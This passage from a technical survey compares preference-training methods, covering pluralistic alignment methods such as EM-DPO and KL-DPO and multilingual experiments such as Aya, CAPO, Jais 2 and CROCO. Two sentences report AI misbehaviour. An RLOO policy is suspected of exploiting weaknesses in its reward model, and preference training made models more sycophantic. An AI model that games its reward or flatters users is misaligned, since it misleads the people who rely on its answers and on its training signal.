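where $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$ in the population and $P_k$ is the probability that policy $k$'s implicit rewards give to the annotator's choice. With three options, $P_k$ is the exponential of the chosen answer's implicit reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three.

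Suppose there are two equally common types and an annotator has made three choices. The first type's policy gives these choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and the second type's policy gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the annotator has an 85% chance of belonging to the first type. After the first choice alone, the chance would have been 64%.

The second step sets each type's share to the average of its probabilities across annotators. It then trains each copy with DPO on all annotators' choices, weighting each choice by the probability that its annotator belongs to that copy's type. The choices of the annotator in the example get 85% of full weight in training the first copy and 15% in training the second. MaxMin-RLHF would assign the same annotator entirely to one type.

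If all copies started out identical and every annotator had equal probabilities, both steps would treat the copies alike, so they would stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start by roughly sorting annotators with k-means, a simple clustering method, and acknowledge that the result can depend on this starting point. The developer must also choose $K$, and memory use grows in proportion to it. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types for both of their datasets, although they had built one of the datasets from three types.

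### Combining the policies by regret

The developer could use all $K$ policies, or combine them into one for users whose type is unknown. To combine them, Chidambaram and colleagues look for a policy $\pi$ that keeps the largest regret of any type as small as possible, with the usual KL penalty. A type's regret is the reward it loses by getting $\pi$ in place of its own policy $\pi_k$:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

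Here $r_k$ is the implicit reward of policy $k$. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards leaves its regret unchanged, so the rule avoids the objection that Shirali and colleagues raise against max-min. In the earlier example, answer 1 has a reward of 3 for type A and 0 for type B, while answer 2 has a reward of 1 for both. Type B loses 1 under answer 1, and type A loses 2 under answer 2. Min-max regret therefore favours answer 1, and raising all of type B's rewards by 5 does not change this. A policy that gives answer 1 two thirds of the time and answer 2 otherwise does better, since each type then loses 0.67 on average.

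But regret depends on which other answers are available. Adding a third answer with a reward of 0 for type A and 5 for type B raises type B's regret to 5 under answer 1 and 4 under answer 2. Answer 2 then ranks above answer 1, even though neither type's reward for either answer has changed.

Computing regret exactly at every training step takes a lot of computation, because the policy must keep generating answers for all $K$ policies to score. Chidambaram and colleagues use a less demanding version in their experiments. It gives each type a weight, trains the combined policy for a few batches of DPO with each annotator weighted by their likely types, measures the regrets, and raises the weights of types with high regret.

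### Results with simulated annotators

Chidambaram and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on two datasets with simulated annotators. The first dataset used 990 phrases that describe personality traits. They invented three personalities, the second being the opposite of the first. Each simulated person chose the most fitting phrase once. Personalities 1 and 2 each made up 30% of the population, and personality 3 made up 40%. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method ranked a group's preferred phrase higher.

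| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known types | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Plain DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

Among the three methods without labels, plain DPO did best for personality 3, which is consistent with the theory because the other two personalities cancel out. EM-DPO did better for the opposed personalities with three options than with pairs, but remained far below DPO with known types. With 256 evaluation examples, chance alone can move each score by about six points. Three-way choices also contain more information simply because each has two rejected phrases. This extra information probably accounts for only part of the gain, because a baseline that used k-means in place of EM-DPO improved by at most 1.6 points from pairs to three options.

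The second dataset was GlobalOpinionQA, with 1,500 simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan answering 32 questions each. Britain was the smallest group, at 15%. Compared with plain DPO, EM-DPO raised accuracy for Britain from 68.1% to 71.0% and for Pakistan from 75.4% to 76.7%, but lowered it for Indonesia from 73.2% to 71.5% and for Mexico from 75.4% to 74.7%. The comparison also gave EM-DPO an advantage, because for each country the researchers used whichever of the four policies had the highest margin on that country's evaluation data.

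EM-DPO had higher reward margins than plain DPO, and even than DPO with country labels, for all four countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the method found structure within countries. But EM-DPO trains its policies over five rounds, which could raise margins without improving the ranking of responses.

The combined policy had a worst-type regret of 1.73 on GlobalOpinionQA, compared with 3.18 for plain DPO, and 3.44 on the personality data, compared with 4.14. The types are inferred, which is why the personality results list four types when the population had three. Some of the improvement may come from longer training. The published settings imply that the combined policy trained on 160,000 examples, more than three times the number of pairs in the GlobalOpinionQA data, and Chidambaram and colleagues don't list a training length for plain DPO.

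An inferred type also may not match any group that people would recognise. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), which infers hidden classes from questionnaire answers, warns against reading them as demographic groups. In its data, gender was related to class membership, but standard demographic variables did not strongly determine it. If a minority's members fall into several types, a model can have low regret for every type and still serve that minority poorly.

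### Preparing for nearby populations

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, don't look for types at all. They start from the distribution $P$ of prompts, answers and choices in the training data, and consider every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of it. They call this collection the uncertainty set, and train the policy for its worst member:

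$$\min_\pi\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big]$$

The protection depends on how the developer measures distance. Xu and colleagues use two measures, and each leads to a different training method.

KL-DPO uses the KL divergence, so it considers only distributions that contain the same examples in different proportions. If a group supplies 10% of the preference pairs, a radius of 0.51 is large enough to include a population where it supplies half. For a group that supplies 1%, the radius must be 1.61, and a group that supplies none gets no protection at any radius.

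Developers can't search all these distributions during training, but the worst one simply weights pair $i$ in proportion to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where $\ell_i$ is the pair's DPO loss and $\tau$ is a temperature that replaces the radius. KL-DPO computes these weights in each batch and then takes a weighted DPO step. Lower temperatures put more weight on the pairs with the highest loss. If one pair's loss is 0.05 higher than another's, it gets 1.6 times the weight at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 22,000 times the weight at $\tau = 0.005$.

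Wasserstein DPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples in one distribution would have to move to produce the other. It can therefore consider prompts and answers that are absent from the data. For small radii, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\|\nabla_{z}\,\ell_i\|^2}$$

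The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as the text $z$ changes. Text can't change by tiny amounts, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. The penalty favours policies whose loss changes little when the wording changes slightly. It requires an extra gradient calculation at each step.

In practice this penalty covers changes in wording but not in people's choices. It might help someone who phrases a request unusually, but not someone who would choose differently between the same two answers. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, warns that the chosen distance may not reflect how similar things seem to people.

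### Whether the worst case is a minority

KL-DPO gives more weight to preference pairs that the policy predicts badly, and these often come from a minority. How much that helps depends on whether the minority asks different questions or wants different answers to the same questions.

Take one prompt with two answers, where a share $p$ of people prefer A. If $h$ is the implicit reward of A minus that of B, the loss on a pair that records a choice of B is higher by exactly $h$. KL-DPO therefore multiplies the relative weight of that choice by $e^{h/\tau}$. Setting the weighted gradient to zero gives

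$$h=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With an 80/20 split, plain DPO ends with a gap of 1.39, while KL-DPO ends with a gap of 0.69 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.13 at $\tau = 0.1$. The gap never becomes negative, so training never favours the minority's answer over the majority's.

When people want opposite things from the same prompt, the only effect of robust training is to keep the policy closer to the reference model. This softens preference collapse, but plain DPO would reach the same policy if the developer raised $\beta$ to $\beta(1+\tau)/\tau$.

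The equivalence assumes a policy that can fit every pair separately. Real models share parameters and training time across pairs, so extra weight on a minority's pairs can help when its members ask about different subjects from the majority or write in a dialect. In those cases, the policy can learn their preferences without contradicting anyone else's.

However, the method can't distinguish such pairs from mistakes. If an annotator clicked the wrong answer, the pair keeps a high loss and gains weight throughout training. KTO does the opposite and largely ignores high-loss pairs. Without group labels or repeated choices from the same person, there is no way to tell from the data which approach is right for a given pair.

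### Tests of robust training

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on simulated preferences that strongly favoured text expressing fear, then tested it as the preferences shifted toward anger. Plain DPO did best while the test preferences resembled the training preferences, but fell behind as they moved away. Both robust methods stayed stable. As expected, they gave up some performance on the original population in exchange for better performance on a changed one.

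They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences that combined a reward model's scores for two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures tested, three of which were not used in training.

The third experiment used standard tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The scores below are percentages. Xu and colleagues ran only KL-DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model because Wasserstein DPO needs more computation.

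| Test | 3B, DPO | 3B, KL-DPO | 3B, Wasserstein DPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KL-DPO ($\tau=0.01$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 55 | 74 | 62 | 62 | 75 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 45 | 46 | 45 | 50 | 51 |
| MATH | 8 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24 | 26 | 25 | 29 | 31 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 36 | 35 | 36 | 44 | 36 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 30 | 32 | 30 | 33 | 37 |

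For the larger model, KL-DPO raised the average of the six tests from 37% to 42%, but its MuSR score was eight points lower than DPO's, and ten points lower at $\tau = 0.005$. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists lower average utility as a possible drawback of robustness, but robustness didn't lower average performance here.

These gains may have occurred only because KL-DPO changed the models less. With plain DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3% on MATH, while a 1-billion-parameter model scored 8%, which suggests that DPO damaged the larger model. These runs used $\beta = 0.01$. By the formula above, KL-DPO with $\tau = 0.01$ would act on conflicting choices like plain DPO with $\beta = 1.01$, about a hundred times higher. Xu and colleagues report no scores for the starting models and no DPO run with a higher $\beta$, either of which would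 help test this explanation.

The three experiments show that robust training can help when a simulated preference changes. None of them involved human groups, so they are weaker evidence about whether it helps Nigerians, older users or speakers of a particular dialect.

### What each method needs in use

The methods also make different demands once people start using the model.

| Method | Needed in the training data | Policies in use | Needed about each user |
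|---|---|---|---|
| Group robust DPO | Group label on every pair | One | Group |
| EM-DPO | Several choices linked to each person, or choices among three or more answers | One per type | Type |
| EM-DPO with min-max regret | Same as EM-DPO | One | Nothing |
| KL-DPO and Wasserstein DPO | Ordinary pairs | One | Nothing |

The second row offers the most to people with opposed tastes because each type gets its own policy, but the developer has to recognise a new user's type. The formula from EM-DPO's first step can identify it from a few choices if the policies predict choices well. With two types of opposite tastes, and policies that give their own type's choices the right probabilities, reaching 95% confidence takes about five choices on average if choices are 76% predictable. It takes about 36 if they are only 60% predictable, which is more than most people would make.

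A single policy avoids that problem but can't give opposed types what each of them wants.

### Tests with people whose attributes are known

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested a related method on real people. Two years after the original PRISM study, they brought back 530 participants from 52 countries and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as Meta released it, another was the same model after plain DPO on all PRISM participants' choices, and a third was a Llama model with no further training, given a prompt describing the participant.

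The fourth used personalised DPO, which learns a short numerical code for each person from their choices and places it before the prompt. Each code is a weighted mixture of shared components, so a person can fall between types instead of belonging to just one of the $K$. Training also produces a generic code for new users.

Participants preferred both DPO models to the other two, but personalised DPO was only marginally better than plain DPO when their choices were pooled. This is possibly because people with different tastes ask different questions, so a pooled model can already adapt to them through the prompt. Averaging over participants could also hide a larger benefit for people with unusual tastes. The preference for the DPO models may not reflect better service alone, since preference training also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with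 the user.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same overall order as the real participants did, but they predicted each person's judgments much less accurately than that person's own repeated judgments did. Simulated annotators may therefore be adequate for comparing methods on average but misleading about who benefits, which EM-DPO's experiments were designed to measure.

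If a developer can label a small part of the data, another option is to use those labels to predict the rest. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) takes 500 labelled examples from PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa and trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations to predict this group's choices. The classifier then predicts the group's choice for every pair in PRISM, about 27,000 in total. DPO on these predicted labels produced answers that were less similar to the group's preferred ones than DPO on all of the group's own labels did, by 3% in one comparison and 0.5% in another. Text similarity is only a rough measure of what the group would prefer, but the result suggests that a few hundred labels from a known minority can replace much of the data it would otherwise have to supply.

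## Preference training in 23 languages: the Aya experiments

Developers seldom know a user's age or politics, but they can usually tell the user's language from the prompt. The policy can also condition on the language, so preferences in different languages conflict less directly than those of two groups who want opposite answers to the same prompt. However, many languages have almost no preference data.

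In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests of how far the effects of preference training transfer between languages. An earlier project, Okapi, had translated preference data into 26 languages and trained a separate model for each, but multilingual models with no preference training outperformed Okapi's models. Dang and colleagues suspected the translated data were the cause.

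Dang and colleagues started from Aya 23 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had gone through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages but no preference training. They call a language "unseen" if it was missing from the preference data, even though Aya could already answer in it.

### Pairs that penalise translated text

Dang and colleagues machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into the other 22 languages. Two models from the company Cohere then answered each prompt. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered in the language of the prompt. Command, which is mainly proficient in English, answered in English, and translation software translated its answer into the prompt's language. A Cohere reward model then picked the better answer.

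The translated answer lost 91% of the time. Dang and colleagues intended this because they wanted to steer Aya away from "translationese", the unnatural phrasing that translation produces.

Training on the English pairs, which contain no translated answers, moves the policy from answering like Command toward answering like Command R+. Training on pairs in the other languages does this too, but it also penalises translated text. When Dang and colleagues added languages to the training data, they therefore changed both the languages covered and the preferences being trained, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

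They built four datasets:

- English only, with 50,000 prompts.
- English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 prompts each.
- All 23 languages, with about 2,200 prompts each, for the same total of 50,000.
- All 23 languages, with 10,000 prompts each, for a total of 230,000.

### An online method for comparison

On each dataset, Dang and colleagues trained one copy of Aya with DPO and another with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method. DPO is offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of stored answers. RLOO is online. The policy writes $k$ new answers to each prompt during training, the reward model scores them, and each answer is compared with the average of the others:

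$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

Dang and colleagues used $k=2$, which reduces the update to

$$\tfrac12\big[R(y_1)-R(y_2)\big]\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

If the two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the RLOO update raises the first answer's log-probability and lowers the second's, each with a weight of 0.75. This resembles a DPO step, except that RLOO samples both answers from the current policy, while DPO's came from Command and Command R+. The same reward model ranked the stored pairs for DPO and scored the new answers for RLOO.

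### English, trained languages and languages left out

GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model with the original Aya on 200 instructions per language. It could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. The table gives win rates in per cent, with the lead (win rate minus loss rate) in brackets.

| Preference data | Method | English | Languages in training | Languages left out | All 23 |
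|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 52.0 (18.5) | 52.0 (18.5) | 42.9 (2.0) | 43.3 (2.7) |
| English only | RLOO | 47.5 (9.0) | 47.5 (9.0) | 46.3 (7.3) | 46.4 (7.5) |
| Five languages | DPO | 50.5 (22.0) | 45.6 (7.9) | 43.3 (3.8) | 43.8 (4.7) |
| Five languages | RLOO | 55.5 (25.0) | 52.6 (15.7) | 54.9 (19.4) | 54.4 (18.6) |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | DPO | 44.5 (8.0) | 47.0 (9.9) | none | 47.0 (9.9) |
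| 23 languages, 50,000 | RLOO | 53.0 (16.0) | 54.0 (16.0) | none | 54.0 (16.0) |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | DPO | 57.5 (26.5) | 50.2 (11.2) | none | 50.2 (11.2) |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | RLOO | 53.0 (18.0) | 53.4 (16.4) | none | 53.4 (16.4) |

The averages for the five trained languages are approximate because they are calculated from rounded averages for all 23 languages and for the 18 left out of training.

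With English-only data, DPO led by 18.5 points in English but by only 2.0 on average in the other 22 languages. Dang and colleagues count this as transfer, but chance alone could move an average over 22 languages by almost 3 points, even if the results in different languages were independent. Their evidence for transfer is much stronger with RLOO. After training on five languages, RLOO did at least as well in the 18 languages left out as in those five.

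Dang and colleagues highlight that RLOO's average win rate rose from 46.4% with English-only data to 54.0% with five languages. In their results table, however, the five-language figure is 54.4%, and 54.0% is the figure for 23 languages with 50,000 prompts. RLOO did not improve further on this test when the number of languages rose from five to 23, while DPO kept improving as languages and data were added.

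The experiments' best win rate, 70.7%, comes from a different task, summarising news articles in 15 languages. RLOO achieved it with 23 training languages and 50,000 prompts. On this task RLOO benefited from the extra languages, rising from 58.0% with English to 65.1% with five languages and 70.7% with 23. DPO's win rates with the same sets of languages were 52.5%, 50.5% and 53.0%. DPO's best model wrote much longer summaries, averaging 234 tokens compared with 171 for RLOO's best and 138 for the original Aya. GPT-4's bias towards long text would have helped DPO here, so it can't explain RLOO's advantage.

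### Why DPO may transfer less

When the training data is only in English, neither method trains the model on any other language. Even the new answers generated during RLOO training are in English, because the prompts are. Any effect on Korean must come through parameters that English and Korean share.

RLOO may transfer better because it corrects Aya's own faults. If Aya tends to ramble or miss part of a request in English, it may do the same in Korean, so a correction in one language could carry over to the other. DPO learns from differences between Command's and Command R+'s answers, some of which may have little to do with how Aya writes. It can also widen the gap between two stored answers without improving what the policy produces, as in the jumper example. Dang and colleagues suggest that online sampling helps a model generalise beyond its training prompts.

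RLOO may also have done better than DPO partly because its training settings let it move further from the original model. Dang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5 for DPO and 0.01 for RLOO, and a learning rate ten times higher for RLOO. They tuned both methods, but 0.5 was the highest $\beta$ they report trying, and 0.01 isn't among the values they list.

A larger move alone doesn't fit the English-only results very well, though, because RLOO gained less than DPO in English and more in other languages. In a direct comparison of these two models on English prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred DPO's answer 46.5% of the time and RLOO's 37.5%. Across all 23 languages, it preferred RLOO's by 44.2% to 40.3%. The English difference could be chance, since 200 prompts leave a lead uncertain by about 13 points either way, but better transfer would produce this pattern.

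### Whether other languages cost English anything

With the total fixed at 50,000 prompts, DPO's lead in English fell from 18.5 points with English-only data to 8.0 with data in 23 languages. Dang and colleagues conclude that DPO is more prone to interference between languages. But the number of English prompts also fell, from 50,000 to about 2,200, so the drop may come from having less English data.

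The five-language dataset and the larger 23-language dataset make a fairer comparison, because both contain 10,000 English prompts. Adding the other 18 languages changed DPO's lead in English from 22.0 to 26.5 points and RLOO's from 25.0 to 18.0, but both changes could be due to chance. These results show no clear sign that adding languages harms performance in English when the amount of English data stays the same.

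With a fixed budget of 50,000 prompts, DPO training on 23 languages instead of English alone raised the average lead from 2.7 to 9.9 points, but it may have lowered the lead in English by about ten points. With RLOO, training on 23 languages raised the lead in English as well.

### The spread between languages

Dang and colleagues report results for each language only for the runs with 230,000 prompts, which included every language. It is therefore unknown how evenly unseen languages benefited from transfer. The table shows each method's lead over the original Aya in the three languages where it was largest and the three where it was smallest.

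| Language | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.5 | 18.0 |
| Hindi | 25.5 | 36.0 |
| Romanian | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| Japanese | 21.5 | 27.5 |
| Persian | 13.5 | 24.0 |
| Dutch | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| French | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Greek | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 23.0 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Spanish | −10.5 | 19.0 |

DPO beat the original model by 11.2 points on average but lost to it in Spanish, where GPT-4 Turbo chose the original model's response in half of all cases and the trained model's in 39.5%. RLOO beat the original model in every language.

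Much of this variation could be noise. If training had helped every language equally, chance alone would still give the leads a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. The actual standard deviation is 7.4 for RLOO, close to that figure, and 8.9 for DPO, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. The Spanish loss isn't reliable by itself, especially since it is the lowest of 23 results. But DPO's benefits do seem to have been uneven, and Spanish has far more text and speakers than most of the languages that gained.

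Win rates against other companies' models vary much more by language. The RLOO model beat Llama 3 8B Instruct in 72.4% of comparisons on average, including 89.0% in Korean but only 37.5% in English, where it lost 59.0%. Most of the average advantage existed before preference training, since the original Aya already won 66.6% of comparisons against the same model.

Dang and colleagues found little change in general abilities after preference training. On school mathematics problems in seven languages, average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 36.1% with DPO and to 35.1% with RLOO. Some individual languages had larger changes. Accuracy in Japanese fell from 12.8% to 8.4% with DPO, and accuracy in Spanish fell from 45.2% to 38.4% with RLOO.

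### What translated data and model judges can hide

Command R+ answers in each language, which keeps translated phrasing out of most preferred answers, but the prompts are still translations. Their topics come from English ChatGPT conversations that users shared, and Dang and colleagues warn that these topics over-represent the Global North. A model trained on this data could write fluent Hindi and still learn mostly from questions that American users ask.

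The test instructions were translated from English, and the people who compiled them deliberately avoided cultural and geographic references. This makes scores easier to compare between languages, but it removes the prompts on which speakers of different languages are most likely to want different answers. The win rates measure whether the answers improved by GPT-4 Turbo's standard, not whether Turkish or Persian speakers would prefer them.

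The preference labels may also be less reliable in some languages. Dang and colleagues checked the reward model against GPT-4 Turbo on 512 pairs of answers per language. The two agreed on 87.3% of pairs on average, with 84.4% in Turkish, 87.9% in English and 91.0% in Portuguese. These figures are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because most pairs have an obvious favourite. If each judge independently picked Command R+'s answer 91% of the time, they would agree on 84% of pairs regardless of anything else about the answers. A reward model's training language may matter less than expected, since *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model trained in another language sometimes gave better results than one trained in the target language.

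Unreliable rewards are especially risky in online training, because the policy can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. In the RLOO run with 230,000 prompts, performance dropped significantly after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy was exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, which may be greater in some languages. They report the best checkpoint from each run, so the table above does not show the decline. DPO did not have this problem, and more data raised its average win rate from 47.0% to 50.2%.

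### CAPO and the strength of each preference

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, try to make direct training itself less sensitive to weak or noisy pairs. They point out that tokenisers split the same sentence into more tokens in some languages than in others, which changes the scale of its log-probability. Confidence-aware preference optimisation (CAPO) therefore adds a ratio to the usual difference, and drops the reference model:

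$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The experiments use $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=2$. The ratio is supposed to grow as the policy becomes more confident in the preferred answer, but in the printed formula it shrinks, because log-probabilities are negative and move closer to zero as an answer becomes more likely. In the jumper example, training moved the preferred answer's log-probability from −42 to −40 and the rejected answer's from −40 to −45. The first term rises from −0.2 to 0.5, while the second falls from 2.10 to 1.78 and cancels almost half of the gain.

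The problem is worse with short answers. Raising $\log\pi(y_w)$ by one unit changes the expression inside the sigmoid by $\beta+\alpha/\log\pi(y_l)$, which is 0.05 when the rejected answer has a log-probability of −40 and zero at −20. Above −20, where the model assigns the rejected answer a fairly high probability, the change is negative, so the loss would push the preferred answer's probability down. The experiments may have used a different loss from the printed one, since Pokharel and colleagues report wider gaps in favour of preferred answers after training.

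They also cite CAPO's lower training loss as a sign of stability, but most of the difference from DPO follows from the formula. When the two answers have similar log-probabilities, the ratio is close to 1, so the expression inside the sigmoid starts near 2 and the loss starts near 0.13, compared with 0.69 for DPO. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the starting loss further without the model learning anything.

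### Eight hundred corrected translations

CAPO's training data are an inventive answer to the shortage of human preference data. Professional translators often correct machine translations, and Pokharel and colleagues treat the corrected version as preferred and the raw one as rejected. They used 100 such pairs for each translation direction, from English into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

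These pairs contain real human judgments, but only about translation. Some contain no judgment because the translator changed nothing. In a German example printed in the paper, the "preferred" and "rejected" sentences are identical. CAPO's advantage over DPO tended to be smaller in languages where the two versions were more alike, but with only eight languages, the correlation of −0.47 could easily be due to chance.

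Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 800 pairs. They report that CAPO ranked pairs correctly 16% more often than DPO on average, and did best in every language except English. The measure uses the policy's own log-probabilities, which favours CAPO because CAPO trains these directly, while DPO trains them only relative to the reference model.

The scores below come from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 Turbo grades answers from 1 to 10 in 80 two-turn conversations per language. French, Spanish and Japanese were not in the training data.

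| Language | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
| German | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.25 | 7.07 |
| Italian | 6.80 | 7.16 | 6.87 | 7.39 |
| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 7.62 |
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 6.72 | 7.40 |
| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.09 |
| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 6.75 | 7.18 |
| Average | 7.03 | 7.09 | 6.95 | 7.40 |

CAPO has the best average, but nearly half of its advantage over DPO comes from Chinese. German got worse under all three methods. DPO also did worse in French and Japanese, so results declined in three of the seven languages despite its small average gain.

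Results on other tests were also mixed. In news summaries, CAPO won at least 56% of comparisons with DPO in Arabic, Chinese, Spanish and Ukrainian, but DPO won 56% in Vietnamese, the language in which CAPO had improved ranking accuracy most. With 50 articles per language, none of these results is clearly different from a tie. On a test of following instructions exactly, CAPO scored 0.29 and DPO 0.23 in Japanese, but their scores differed by 0.02 or less in English, French and Spanish. The results are promising for so little data, but they don't establish that weighting by confidence makes DPO fairer between languages.

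### Jais 2, a pipeline built for Arabic

A developer can also concentrate on one neglected language from the start. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes Arabic-English models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, developed by the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the companies Inception and Cerebras. The team pre-trained them on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion tokens of other text, code and mathematics. The fine-tuning data cover several Arabic dialects and subjects such as poetry, cuisine and Islamic law.

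For DPO, the team assembled over 200,000 preference pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. They rewrote prompts from public preference collections and had Jais answer each one. A leading language model then criticised each answer and supplied a better one. The data is partly on-policy because the rejected answers contain Jais's own mistakes, unlike those in the Aya pairs. The preferred answers come from another model.

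The preference data is therefore less specific to Arabic than the rest of the pipeline, and the team doesn't say how many of the 200,000 pairs are in Arabic. They report that DPO improved instruction following in both Arabic and English, but they give no before-and-after scores when describing preference training. The training recipe also includes group relative policy optimisation, so the finished models' scores combine the effects of several stages.

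The Jais models score well in Arabic. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.4%, compared with 70.0% for the next best open model of up to 13 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 79.4%, compared with 74.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. On AraGen, in which a language model grades written answers to Arabic questions, the two Jais models scored 58.6% and 70.7%, and their closest rivals scored 53.2% and 62.6%. The team describes the English results only as competitive.

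Even a result for Arabic alone is an average over dialects. The team tested translation into English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller Jais model scored 40.0 on Levantine Arabic but 13.7 on Najdi, a dialect of central Saudi Arabia. A 7-billion-parameter Command model for Arabic did better on Najdi (41.0) than on Levantine (26.7).

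## Preference training without preference data in the language

Most languages have no preference data of their own. Aya 23 was trained on translated preference pairs to address this. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) instead has the model being trained write all the answers in the target language, and a reward model trained only on English preferences chooses between them. DPO then trains the model on the resulting pairs.

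This approach brings back the reward model to label answers, as some of Meng and colleagues' experiments did. The model scores the stored answers only once, before training starts. But DPO then learns any mistakes the model makes about a language as preferences.

### Two answers out of 64

Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 English prompts from an open instruction dataset and machine-translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. For each prompt in each language, the model wrote 64 answers and the reward model gave each a score $R$. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the one with the highest score. The rejected answer $y_l$ is the one whose score lies closest to two standard deviations below the mean:

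$$y_w=\arg\max_{y} R(x,y),\qquad y_l=\arg\min_{y}\big|R(x,y)-(\mu_x-2\sigma_x)\big|$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 64 scores. Earlier work on English found that using a rejected answer from this region trains a model better than using the worst answer.

Suppose the scores for a Danish prompt have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, so the rejected answer is the one nearest to −2. If the reward model scored every Danish answer 5 points too low, the mean would also drop by 5, and the rule would pick the same two answers. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant wouldn't change the choice either. The reward model therefore has to rank Danish answers correctly against each other, but it doesn't have to score them on the same scale as English ones.

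This argument is weaker when the model trains on all seven languages together. The appendix to *CROCO* describes pairs whose two answers are in different languages. In such pairs, a general bias against Danish would make the Danish answer the rejected one. The bias is probably small for the larger of the two models tested, since its mean scores differ by at most 0.9 points between languages, compared with a standard deviation of about 6.

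Mixed-language pairs also teach the model which language to answer in. When Zhang and colleagues put the prompt in the language of the rejected answer, test scores fell in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French. This is consistent with DPO penalising the model for replying in the user's language.

### Why a scorer trained on English can rank other languages

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the idea directly on reward models. They trained one reward model on 86,000 English preference pairs and four others on machine translations of the same pairs. They measured how often each model picked the better of two answers in a translated test. Each table cell gives the accuracy in per cent for reward models built on 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen.

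| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 / 75.5 | 79.3 / 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 / 75.8 | 79.0 / 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 / 68.5 | 71.6 / 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 / 69.4 | 70.2 / 72.2 |

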